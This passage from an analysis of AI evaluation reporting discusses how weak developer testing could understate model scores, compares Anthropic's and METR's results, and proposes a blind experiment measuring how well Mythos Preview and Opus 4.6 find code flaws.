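The last item would have exposed the gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores immediately. But rules like these can't make a company try hard. A developer could report a weak test in full detail, and only someone who repeated it with more effort would discover that the score was too low. The system card for Mythos Preview includes a list of later corrections, one of them about material that had actually come from Opus 4.6. Publishing corrections is good practice, but it depends on Anthropic noticing its own mistakes or on somebody else being able to check.

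Naming the version beside every Mythos Preview score would have taken little effort and prevented much of the argument about GPT-5.5. Measuring how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws would take an experiment. Evaluators with METR's level of access could give both models the same unexamined code and the same budget, then have experts check the reports without knowing which model wrote each one. Anthropic could publish the result without revealing any unpatched flaws.
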